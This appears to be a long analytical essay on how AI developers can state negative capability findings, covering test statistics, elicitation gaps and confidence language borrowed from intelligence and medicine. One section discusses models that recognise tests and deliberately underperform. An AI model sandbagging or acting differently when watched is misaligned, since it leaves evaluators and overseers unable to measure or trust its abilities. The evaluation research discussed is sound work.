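Developers usually test for many dangerous abilities, and each test can be wrong. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* illustrates this by simulating a school district that compares two groups of 100 pupils on 20 outcomes. When the groups did not really differ, the chance of at least one false finding was 64%, and the average number of false findings was one.

In a test for absence, the equivalent of a false finding is declaring a capability absent when it is present. If a model were exactly at the threshold for 20 capabilities, and testers ran an independent test for each at the 5% level, they would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of wrongly declaring at least one absent.

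Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities, m. With 20 capabilities, the permitted error per test falls from 5% to 0.25%, and to rule out a success rate of 5%, testers need 117 straight failures per capability instead of 59. The Simes method is more lenient. It ranks the tests' p-values (the probability of so few successes if the model were at the threshold) from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with i × 0.05/m. But it requires the tests to be independent or related in certain ways, and on its own it shows only that at least one capability is below its threshold.

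Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it harder to establish that a capability is absent. In the school simulation, the Bonferroni correction kept the chance of any false finding near 5% but detected only about 1.3 of the 3 real effects. A developer that applied it to a long list of capabilities would report more of them as "not ruled out", including some that the model lacks.

Whether a report needs to correct for multiple tests depends on what it claims. A table with 20 separate verdicts needs a correction, because readers may rely on any single row. A developer needs no correction if it claims only that the model has none of the 20 capabilities, and claims this only if the model passes every test. A model that has even one of the capabilities has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that capability, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all 20.

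### When the ability is certain and the rate is not

A single valid success shows that a model can do a task but gives little information about how often it will succeed. The AI Security Institute built a simulated attack on a corporate network, called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. In May 2026 the institute tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the model, which finished the exercise in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

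The exact 95% interval for 3 successes in 10 runs is about 7% to 65%. At the lower end, a model would have only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or more times, and at the upper end only a 2.5% chance of succeeding three or fewer times. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is about 26% to 88%. Both results show that the model can complete the exercise under the institute's conditions, but we learn little about its reliability from either. An attacker would need more than 40 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success if the success rate were 7%, but only three if it were 65%.

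The results also don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better, even though it succeeded six times and the older one three times. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would get six or more of the nine by chance about 18% of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the institute would need roughly 42 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

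*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes "certification", which puts an upper limit on one model's rate of harmful output, from the harder task of detecting a difference between two models. Testers need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harm rates of 1% and 0.5%. HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 prompts, has a 19% chance of detecting it. But 400 independent prompts without a harmful answer would be enough to put one model's rate below 1%, so a test suite can support a claim of near-absence even if it is far too small to rank two models.

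More lopsided results are informative even in small samples. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 full runs of the institute's later simulation. Applying the zero-success formula to failures instead of successes gives a lower bound on its success rate of 0.05^(1/11), or about 76%, with 95% confidence.

The newer Mythos checkpoint also overturned a negative result. It solved "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had passed that exercise before, including the earlier version of Mythos, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A report that concluded from the earlier failures that the model lacked the ability might have been wrong even then. If the earlier version had failed ten times, for instance, its success rate could still have been as high as 26%.

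Rapid progress is another reason not to apply a negative finding to later models. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend.

### What more attempts cannot fix

All these bounds assume that the attempts are a fair sample of what the model could do for someone who wanted to cause harm. If that assumption is wrong, more attempts do not help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests are, in general, "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

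Weak elicitation is the best documented of these problems. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common class of software flaw. Another team, Project Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. A thousand more attempts with the original setup would have produced a very narrow confidence interval around 5% without revealing that the model could do better.

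Testers can get some warning of this by varying the effort. In the network exercise, the institute gave models up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still rising at that limit, according to The Decoder. A failure in that exercise is therefore evidence only about what the model can do within that budget. Older models such as GPT-4o level off early, so a larger budget probably wouldn't change their results. But better tools could still improve performance sharply after it has leveled off, as the Naptime result shows.

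Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's abilities, because no principled method can tell testers when elicitation is complete. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* instead defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The two positions are closer than they look, because Barnett and Thiergart accept that for misuse, testers need only find what human attackers could elicit, even though a model's full potential may be unknowable.

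To show that a capability is absent, testers have to be better than attackers at drawing it out of the model. They can gain an advantage by using a version of the model that has no safety training, or by training it further on the dangerous task. They lose this advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state. A report can therefore have good grounds for saying that a novice couldn't get a capability from a model, but not that an intelligence service couldn't. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that developers don't try hard enough to draw out capabilities and share too little for outsiders to judge how much they have missed.

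If a model fails the same task 59 times, testers can put an upper limit on its success rate for that task. If it fails once at each of 59 tasks drawn at random from a large pool, they can put a limit only on its average success rate across the pool. Suppose a model always solves 4% of the tasks in the pool and never solves the rest. It has a 9% chance of failing all 59 tasks drawn. The testers would then be correct to conclude that its average is below 5%, but an attacker could still use the model for the tasks it always solves. For a dangerous capability, the model's success rate on its best task may matter most.

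Real attacks are not drawn at random from a test pool either. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski) works out when tests on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. In one of its two settings, a model has to perform across several environments, and the number of tests required depends on how much those environments differ, as measured by their "χ²-radius". This kind of result helps only when testers can describe the family in advance, so it doesn't cover attackers' uses that nobody anticipated.

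### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

Refusals can greatly distort a score. If a model refuses 90% of requests and succeeds at half of those it accepts, testers who count refusals as failures will record a success rate of 5%, but someone who gets around the refusals will see 50%. OpenAI instead counted refusals as successes in one of Astra's biology tests.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues measured knowledge and refusals separately in models that are now old (*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, 2025). They estimated knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused, and compliance with 39 open-ended questions that a safety filter had classed as unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on knowledge, but o1 complied with only 10 to 15% of the unsafe requests, while GPT-4o complied with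 about half. A tester who had seen only the answers to those requests could easily have thought that o1 knew much less than GPT-4o.

Bowen and colleagues therefore want developers to report results both with and without safeguards. Results without safeguards show what the model could do if someone stole it or disabled its safeguards, and only these results can support a claim that a capability is absent. Results with safeguards show how well the safeguards work. The labels on results can also mislead. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as run "without guardrails", but Bowen and colleagues note that the models in them still refused requests.

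Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, or underperform on purpose. Their failures would then show only how they act when they believe they are being tested, and a longer test would not help. Barnett and Thiergart discuss further training as a remedy, since it may force a model to use an ability it has been holding back. This might work where humans can supply correct examples, such as known software flaws. It would not work for an attack that no human has thought of, because there would be no examples to train on.

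*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that if a model can underperform deliberately, every statement about its abilities carries an error that nobody can measure. The paper's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use, therefore relies on monitoring and physical safeguards rather than capability tests. The monitoring examines the code that the AI agent produces, and the physical safeguards are meant to hold however capable the agent is. This is a sound way to avoid claiming that an ability is absent, but it requires safeguards that work against a more capable model than the testers have seen.

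### Stating the assumptions and leaving a margin

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers should publish and justify the assumptions behind their negative findings, and that outside experts should review them. For an existing model, the main assumptions are that the testers have considered every relevant route to harm, that failure at the proxy tasks implies failure at the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. Without this justification, the results would support no conclusion beyond the specific tests. Developers could withhold from the public any details that would alert attackers to new threats.

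Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, where the standard is what an attacker could achieve. They see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find routes to harm that humans would miss. They also want regulators to halt development when a developer's justification is inadequate. Since they believe many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, this rule could stop much of the work on the strongest models. The case for disclosure does not depend on the rule, because a published assumption such as "no attacker will have better tools than ours" gives outsiders a specific claim to check.

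Bowen and colleagues offer a more permissive reply. They agree that tests may seriously underestimate a model's capabilities, but expect that decision-makers can manage this by treating results as lower bounds and keeping a conservative safety margin. For example, if a success rate of 50% would be dangerous, a developer could strengthen its safeguards at 25%, to allow for attackers who achieve twice the testers' success rate.

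A margin works only if someone can estimate the most that testing could have missed. The Naptime team improved GPT-4 Turbo's success rate fourteenfold, so a margin designed for a doubling would have been too small. Developers could learn from experience with many models how much later elicitation usually adds, and set the margin accordingly. That would not help with a model that underperforms on purpose, because the gap between its score and its real ability could be of any size. The choice of margin is an assumption about how much the testers have missed, so a developer that relies on a margin should state its size and the evidence for it.

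## How do intelligence agencies, climate scientists and medical reviewers express confidence?

Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and medical reviewers all draw conclusions from incomplete evidence, and other people act on those conclusions. Intelligence agencies and the United Nations' climate panel rate likelihood and confidence on separate scales. Medical reviewers usually report the size of an effect as a number and rate how much to trust it. AI developers could borrow any of these scales, though intelligence agencies have found that readers can misunderstand even carefully labeled judgments.

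### What "serious possibility" meant

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, describes what followed in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the board had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from a 20% chance of an attack to an 80% chance.

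The official could clear up his misunderstanding by asking. The writers' disagreement was more serious because none of them knew about it. They had worked over the sentence and approved it without discovering that some of them thought an attack likely and others thought it unlikely. A safety panel could easily approve the words "we cannot rule out" without discovering a similar disagreement among its members.

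Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to attach numbers to the words. They first listed eleven phrases and gave each its own odds, but found the distinctions finer than their evidence could support. Their second attempt started from the numbers and had five grades:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
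- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

They kept "possible" off this list. They wanted analysts to use it only for something important that was neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the analysts could not estimate. They also ruled out adding modifiers, as in "serious possibility" and "distinct possibility". In Kent's example, any of the ten horses in a race can possibly win, so a bettor learns nothing about the odds from the word.

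Some of the wording problems Kent found are also common in AI reports. He noticed that "the Soviets could develop such a radar" may mean that they are able to, or only that they might. "The model could help a novice" is ambiguous in the same way. Kent also listed "we believe" as a synonym for "probable". By his table, OpenAI's statement that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold would imply about a one in four chance that Astra did not meet it, which is probably more doubt than OpenAI meant to convey.

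The word "improbable" can also mislead. Kent pointed out that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that a reader who sees "improbable" will probably interpret it more negatively than the writer intended. A 30% chance that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would justify a great deal of precaution, but calling it "improbable" would make precaution seem less necessary.

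In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Kent's colleague Wark reported a survey that found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. Kent's chart met with indifference and some mockery, and he gave up trying to have it printed in the back of every estimate.

### The American and British likelihood scales

US and British intelligence agencies later adopted scales much like Kent's. ODNI, which coordinates US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to choose their likelihood words from a fixed list in its Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). According to the UK government, British Defence Intelligence developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s. The current version appears in the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

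| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | 25–35% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | 55–75% |
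| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | 80–90% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

ODNI has amended Directive 203 since 2015, mainly to reorganize its complaints office and require annual training, but has kept this scale. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, still listed the 2015 version in July 2026.

The two scales are similar but not interchangeable. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. Adjacent American ranges share an endpoint, so 20% can be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British ranges have gaps between them, so an analyst whose estimate is 22% has to round up or down. A report that borrows these words should therefore state which scale it uses.

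In research published in 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested the climate panel's likelihood words on readers in 24 countries. Readers tended to place the words closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could refer to the official scale. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the word. An AI developer that writes "unlikely (20–45%)" each time will probably communicate better than one that defines "unlikely" in an appendix.

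### Three levels of confidence

The word "likely" doesn't describe the evidence behind a judgment, so the agencies also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. Directive 203 does not define these levels. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, defined them in a 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program, reprinted in Treverton's *CIA Support to Policymakers* (2013).

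High confidence generally means the information is of high quality, or the nature of the question allows a solid judgment. Moderate confidence means the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough or corroborated enough for a higher rating. Low confidence means the information is questionable or too fragmentary to support solid inferences, or analysts have serious concerns about the sources. The council added that even a high-confidence judgment might be wrong.

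Analysts used to put likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. In the Iran estimate they assessed "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some material usable in a weapon. A reader can easily take this as one vague doubt and miss that the analysts thought the event more likely than not. Directive 203 now forbids combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Under this rule the analysts would state their confidence in a second sentence, where they could also give a reason, as in "Iran probably has imported some weapons-usable material. We have low confidence in this judgment because our reports are fragmentary."

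The rule arose because senior readers were frustrated by confusing confidence statements, according to a National Intelligence University discussion paper released in 2024 but written with information up to April 2019. In 2013 a senior official, Robert Cardillo, told analysts preparing the president's daily briefing to separate confidence from likelihood, and ODNI added the rule to the directive in 2015.

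Agencies still disagreed under the rule about what earns each level. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources, but some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them. Analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default for most reports. A rating that nearly every judgment receives gives readers little information, and an AI developer that adopted the three words without criteria would probably have the same problem.

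British analysts use a more structured method. They assess the information, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then choose one of the same three ratings and add a short statement of where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgment and, where appropriate, what would increase their confidence. For an AI test, evaluators might write that their confidence is moderate because no novices took part, and that a trial with novices would raise it.

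### The 2007 estimate on Iran

The estimate *Iran: Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* shows how separate confidence levels work on a question about capability. The agencies had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2002, so they took great care with this estimate. According to Treverton, it ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes. New information arrived when the draft was nearly finished, and the analysts delayed the estimate for months to check whether Iran had planted it.

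In the 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran, US intelligence agencies reported high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. They had moderate-to-high confidence that Iran was at least keeping open the option of developing weapons, and moderate confidence that it had not restarted the program by mid-2007. They did not know whether Iran intended at that time to develop weapons. The Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the whole program.

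Separating these claims was useful because the evidence for one was not enough to judge the others. A spy's report that engineers had stopped work in 2003 would be weak evidence of what Iran's leaders wanted in 2007. Similarly, an AI evaluator could have high confidence that a model broke into a simulated network and low confidence that it would succeed against a real one.

The estimate also shows that high confidence can be misplaced. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) noted that in 2005 the same agencies had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Two years later they no longer claimed to know whether it was. But intelligence officials were still reaffirming the 2007 judgment in early 2012.

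Confidence labels also could not make clear what "nuclear weapons program" meant. A footnote limited the term to weapon design and secret uranium work and excluded Iran's declared enrichment. But producing enough enriched uranium was the slowest step toward a bomb, and the agencies had not changed their estimate of when Iran could do it. The halt therefore mattered less than it seemed to. Treverton finds that the published summary never explained this.

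The agencies had written the estimate for officials who knew the subject well. President Bush decided to release its summary, partly because he expected it to leak, although the Director of National Intelligence had adopted a policy against publishing such summaries little more than a month earlier. Many readers stopped at the first clause. Mother Jones' *New Iran NIE Shocker* proposed the headline "Iran halted nuclear weapons program in 2003", without a confidence level. Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*, called the same conclusion a "stunning bombshell" that had set back American efforts to contain Iran. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, declared a "great victory", and Bush later wrote that support for new sanctions had faded in Europe, Russia and China.

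Some readers did use the confidence levels. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs (2007) contrasted the agencies' high confidence that Iran had stopped with their only moderate confidence that it had not started again. This skeptical reading is fair, and it would have been impossible if the agencies had given the whole estimate one rating.

John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, asked why the halt came first if it was not the most important finding. It came first because the agencies' rules required analysts to highlight judgments that had changed. Treverton thinks Bolton had a point and suggests that the summary should have opened with a prominent warning that it did not cover Iran's civil nuclear program. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, later proposed a pie chart of everything the government wanted to know, with a larger slice for whether Iran was enriching uranium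 than for whether it was designing a weapon. An equivalent AI evaluation report would state at the top which part of a threat the tests covered and how much of the danger depends on the rest.

### How decision-makers use confidence

A confidence level such as "moderate" can refer to several things. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, separate confidence into three parts. The first is the reliability of the available evidence, or how much a judgment depends on facts about the case instead of prior assumptions. The second is the range of reasonable opinion, or how far apart well-informed people's judgments could be. The third is responsiveness to new information, or how much the judgment would probably change with further study, given the time and money available.

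The search for Osama bin Laden shows why it matters how much new information could change an estimate. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was in a compound in Abbottabad at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. In the fall of 2010 President Obama asked for more information. By the next spring the agencies had tried every practical way to get it, and the evidence was still inconclusive. Waiting had become riskier and was unlikely to reveal much more, so Obama ordered the raid.

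In 2007 analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria had a military purpose, but they had not found the other parts of a weapons program. Michael Hayden, the CIA director, told President Bush that "of course" the reactor was part of such a program, but that he could report this only with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike. The reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb, so there was time to learn more.

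Hayden's briefing raises the question of whether a judgment can be both nearly certain and low-confidence. The National Intelligence University's paper describes "almost certainly" followed by "low confidence" as nonsensical. Whether the pairing makes sense depends on what the writer means by confidence. A probability should already reflect what its author expects to learn, so today's figure must equal the average of the figures that new evidence might produce. If someone believes a claim at 95%, the chance that new evidence will lower that to 20% or less is at most 0.05/0.8, or about 6%. They therefore can't be almost certain and also expect to change their mind, but they can be almost certain mainly because of background knowledge, with little direct evidence about the case, as Hayden was. A report that pairs the two needs to explain why confidence is low.

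Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether professionals respond to these distinctions. In August 2016 they surveyed 223 people at the National War College, most of them US military officers and about a third from civilian agencies. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel. In the rescue scenario, for example, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a certain building at either 60% or 75%. The researchers also randomly varied whether the analysts had little or much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their assessment. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed with four statements, including that decision-makers should approve the operation and that they should gather more information first.

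Every part of confidence affected at least two of the four ratings, separately from the probability. Whether the assessment could change had twice as large an effect on participants' decisions about waiting as on any other rating. Support for acting depended on probability, disagreement among the analysts and whether the assessment could change. The effect of reliable evidence on support just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

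The participants were right to treat the possibility that an estimate will change as a reason to wait. Suppose a precaution costs 10 units and would prevent a loss of 50, and the chance that the danger is real is 15%. The expected loss without the precaution is 7.5 units, less than the precaution costs, so someone who must decide now should skip the precaution. Now suppose a quick test would move the probability either to 60%, which would happen a quarter of the time, or to zero. The decision-maker could then take the precaution only when the probability rose to 60%, at an average cost of 2.5 units instead of 7.5, so the test is worth up to 5 units. If no available test could change the 15% estimate, testing would be worth nothing, even though the probability is the same.

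In a second experiment, with 1,000 people recruited online, Friedman and Zeckhauser found that even untrained forecasters could consistently tell the three parts apart when making political forecasts. Both results are encouraging, but the officers in the first experiment read full descriptions such as "little reliable evidence" rather than the label "low confidence". The results show that professionals can use information about confidence when someone spells it out, but not that the three official labels convey that information. The complaints that led to the rule in Directive 203 suggest that the labels often fail to convey it.

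### Evidence and agreement in climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, asks its authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They also rate the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. Together these ratings determine one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Confidence increases with stronger evidence and greater agreement.

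Rating evidence and agreement separately helps when experts have good data and still disagree. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that detailed, rigorous climate models can still give substantially different answers. In an AI evaluation, a developer might have several careful tests that point in different directions, or a single weak test that everyone interprets the same way. Calling both "moderate confidence" would hide the difference. Agreement is persuasive only to the extent that the studies or experts reached their conclusions independently.

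The IPCC has a separate likelihood scale, which authors generally use only when they have high or very high confidence and can quantify the uncertainty. Its terms cover different ranges from the intelligence agencies' terms. For example, "very likely" means at least 90% to the IPCC and 80–95% to American intelligence analysts. Withholding a likelihood when confidence is low keeps weak guesses from seeming authoritative. But AI developers cannot wait for high confidence before deciding on safeguards, and a decision-maker who receives no estimate will have to make their own.

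### Named defects in medical evidence

Medical reviewers often use GRADE, a system for rating how certain they are about the effect of a treatment. It has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers only watch what happens, usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five defects:

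- risk of bias, such as a trial that lost many of its participants
- inconsistency between studies
- indirectness, when the people, treatments or outcomes studied differ from those in question
- imprecision, when the results fit both a large effect and none
- publication bias, when unfavorable results have probably gone unpublished

A serious defect usually lowers the rating by one level, and a very serious defect by two. Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for instance when the effect is very large.

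A similar procedure would work well for human uplift trials. The 153-person laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant effect. Someone using it to judge a late-2026 model would lower the rating for indirectness, because the newer model is much stronger. If the trial's margin of error included a worrying effect, they would lower the rating again for imprecision. The evidence that the newer model gives no significant help would then rate as low, even if the researchers had run the trial perfectly.

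GRADE's main advantage over the intelligence agencies' levels is that the reviewer has to name each defect. A critic who thinks the rating should be moderate can argue about the age of the models without reopening everything else. The ratings still involve judgment, since reviewers may disagree about whether a defect is serious. GRADE was also designed for estimates of an average effect across many patients, so it would need some adaptation for questions such as whether a particular model can carry out a particular kind of attack.

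### Rewriting "we cannot rule out"

"We cannot rule out that the model meets the threshold" puts only a lower limit on the probability. If a developer treats a capability as ruled out when its probability is below 1%, the phrase means that the probability is at least 1%. Two people who put the probability at 5% and 60% can both sign the statement, much as Kent's colleagues all agreed to "serious possibility" while having different odds in mind.

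In the 2007 estimate, the intelligence agencies used "we cannot rule out" more narrowly, for an unlikely or remote event whose consequences were serious enough to mention. A reader who knew that convention would have taken OpenAI's use of the phrase for Astra in August 2026 to mean less than an even chance. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI decided that the model met the threshold. Outsiders can't tell from the wording whether the new evidence changed the company's view or it had thought so all along.

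A developer that puts the probability at 5% could write: "It is very unlikely (about 5%) that the model meets the threshold. We have high confidence in this estimate because skilled testers with good tools repeatedly failed at a step the attack requires." One that puts it at 60% could write: "The model probably meets the threshold (about 60%). We have low confidence in this estimate because the model did well on written tests, but nobody has run a trial with novices."

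These statements can lead to different decisions. If the burden of a filter on dangerous requests is a fiftieth of the harm it would prevent, the filter is worth having at any probability above 2%, so both statements justify it. If the burden of a long release delay is a fifth of the harm it would prevent, the developer should delay only above 20%, which only the second statement justifies. The confidence levels matter for testing. In the second case, a trial with novices could plausibly move the estimate to 20% or 90%, so the developer has a strong reason to run one before committing to any burdensome measure.

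Sometimes testers have no basis for an estimate, perhaps because the test broke down. Kent would have let them write only "possible". They could help more by giving a wide range, such as 5% to 60%, and stating that their confidence is low and why. A decision-maker then knows that the range includes both cases above, and that the first step is to repair the test.

Many analysts object that numbers make judgments look more precise than the evidence allows. One of Kent's colleagues accused him of giving language a "bogus precision". The UK government gives the same reason for using words in its assessments, since most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data. The concern is reasonable because "60%" looks like a measurement, and a reader may not realize it came from a discussion among six people.

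A manager who reads a vague phrase such as "we cannot rule out" and must decide whether to delay a release will still act on some probability, and without guidance that probability may be far from what the testers believe. Writers can avoid false precision by giving a range as wide as their doubt, and can use the confidence level to show how solid that range is. Every term in the British yardstick already stands for a published range.

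Experiments give the objection partial support. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested it on national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. Decision-makers given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information, the opposite of what critics had feared. But when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers worsened their overconfidence, especially among those who were poor at the task.

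Overconfidence is common in this profession. Jeffrey Friedman studied about 2,000 officials for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). The Japan Times' *Decision maker be careful of loudest voices* (2025) reports that he analyzed more than 60,000 assessments by these officials, who came from over 40 NATO allies and partners, and found that they tended to be too sure of what they knew. There is no reason to assume that AI evaluators are less overconfident.

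Numerical probabilities also make it possible to detect overconfidence. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower scores are better. If later tests show that the model meets the threshold, the developer that wrote 60% scores 0.16 and the one that wrote 5% scores 0.90. One such result proves little, since unlikely things do happen, but a developer that kept score over dozens of judgments could check whether the claims it rated at 5% proved true about 5% of the time. "We cannot rule out" can't be scored this way because it is compatible with either outcome.

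## How does one piece of evidence come to be counted as several?

When several reports repeat the same piece of evidence, readers who don't notice the common origin count it several times. They then think the claim it supports is better supported than it is.

Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Three results then arrive, each four times as likely to appear if the model has the ability as if it lacks it. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, works with odds. If the results are independent, the testers multiply:

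new odds = old odds × 4 × 4 × 4

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 4 for each of the three results gives odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. If all three results repeat one observation, the testers should multiply by 4 only once, which gives odds of 1 to 1, or 50%.

Evaluators often don't know whether results share an origin. Suppose each of three results has an 80% chance of appearing if the model has the ability and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that all three repeat one observation, and that they are otherwise independent. If the model has the ability, all three appear with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³, or 0.656. If it lacks the ability, the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³, or 0.104. The likelihood ratio in favor of the ability is therefore about 6.3 to 1, compared with 64 to 1 if the results were known to be independent.

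| How the three results are related | Combined weight | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 64 to 1 | 94% |
| 10% chance that all three repeat one observation | 20 to 1 | 83% |
| Two repeat one observation, the other is independent | 16 to 1 | 80% |
| 50% chance that all three repeat one observation | 6.3 to 1 | 61% |
| All three repeat one observation | 4 to 1 | 50% |

Even a slight suspicion that results share an origin matters, because if a claim is false, three results that support it are more likely to be one false alarm repeated than three separate false alarms.

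### Circular reporting and the Admiralty code

In circular reporting, a claim from one source comes back through other channels and looks like confirmation. Suppose a defector talks to one country's intelligence service, which shares his account with two allies. Each ally removes his name to protect him and circulates a summary. An analyst elsewhere now has reports from three governments and no way to see that they all came from one man. If a summary returns to the first service, officers there may take it as confirmation of the account they shared.

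NATO members and some other countries grade intelligence reports with the Admiralty code, which grew out of British naval intelligence around the time of the Second World War. A letter rates the source from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source that can't be judged. A number rates the information from 1 ("confirmed by other independent sources") to 5 ("improbable"), with 6 for information that can't be assessed. Analysts choose the letter and the number separately because a source's general reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true.

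An unconfirmed report gets a 2, "probably true", if it is logical and fits what analysts already know. It rises to 1 only when independent sources confirm it. An analyst who mistakes a repetition for a new source will therefore raise the report to a 1 without having learned anything. The code doesn't record how two reports are related, so the analyst has to find that out before choosing the number.

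### Curveball and Iraq's biological weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had an active biological weapons program, larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War. After the 2003 invasion, the team searching for the weapons found that Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks soon after the Gulf War. A presidential inquiry, the WMD Commission, found in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the agencies had based their judgment mainly on one man's reporting.

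An Iraqi chemical engineer with the code name Curveball told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was producing biological agents in mobile plants. That service passed his claims to the Pentagon's human-intelligence service, which distributed almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The foreign service would not let the Americans question him, and the Pentagon's service made no attempt to check his truthfulness because it saw itself as only a "conduit".

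Analysts' wording became firmer. In December 2000 they wrote that "credible reporting from a single source suggests" Iraq had produced biological agents, and that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 they judged that Iraq "continues to produce" them, and a year later that it "has" biological weapons. They called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning only that his account was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have thought they trusted him. The Admiralty code rates the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of the information.

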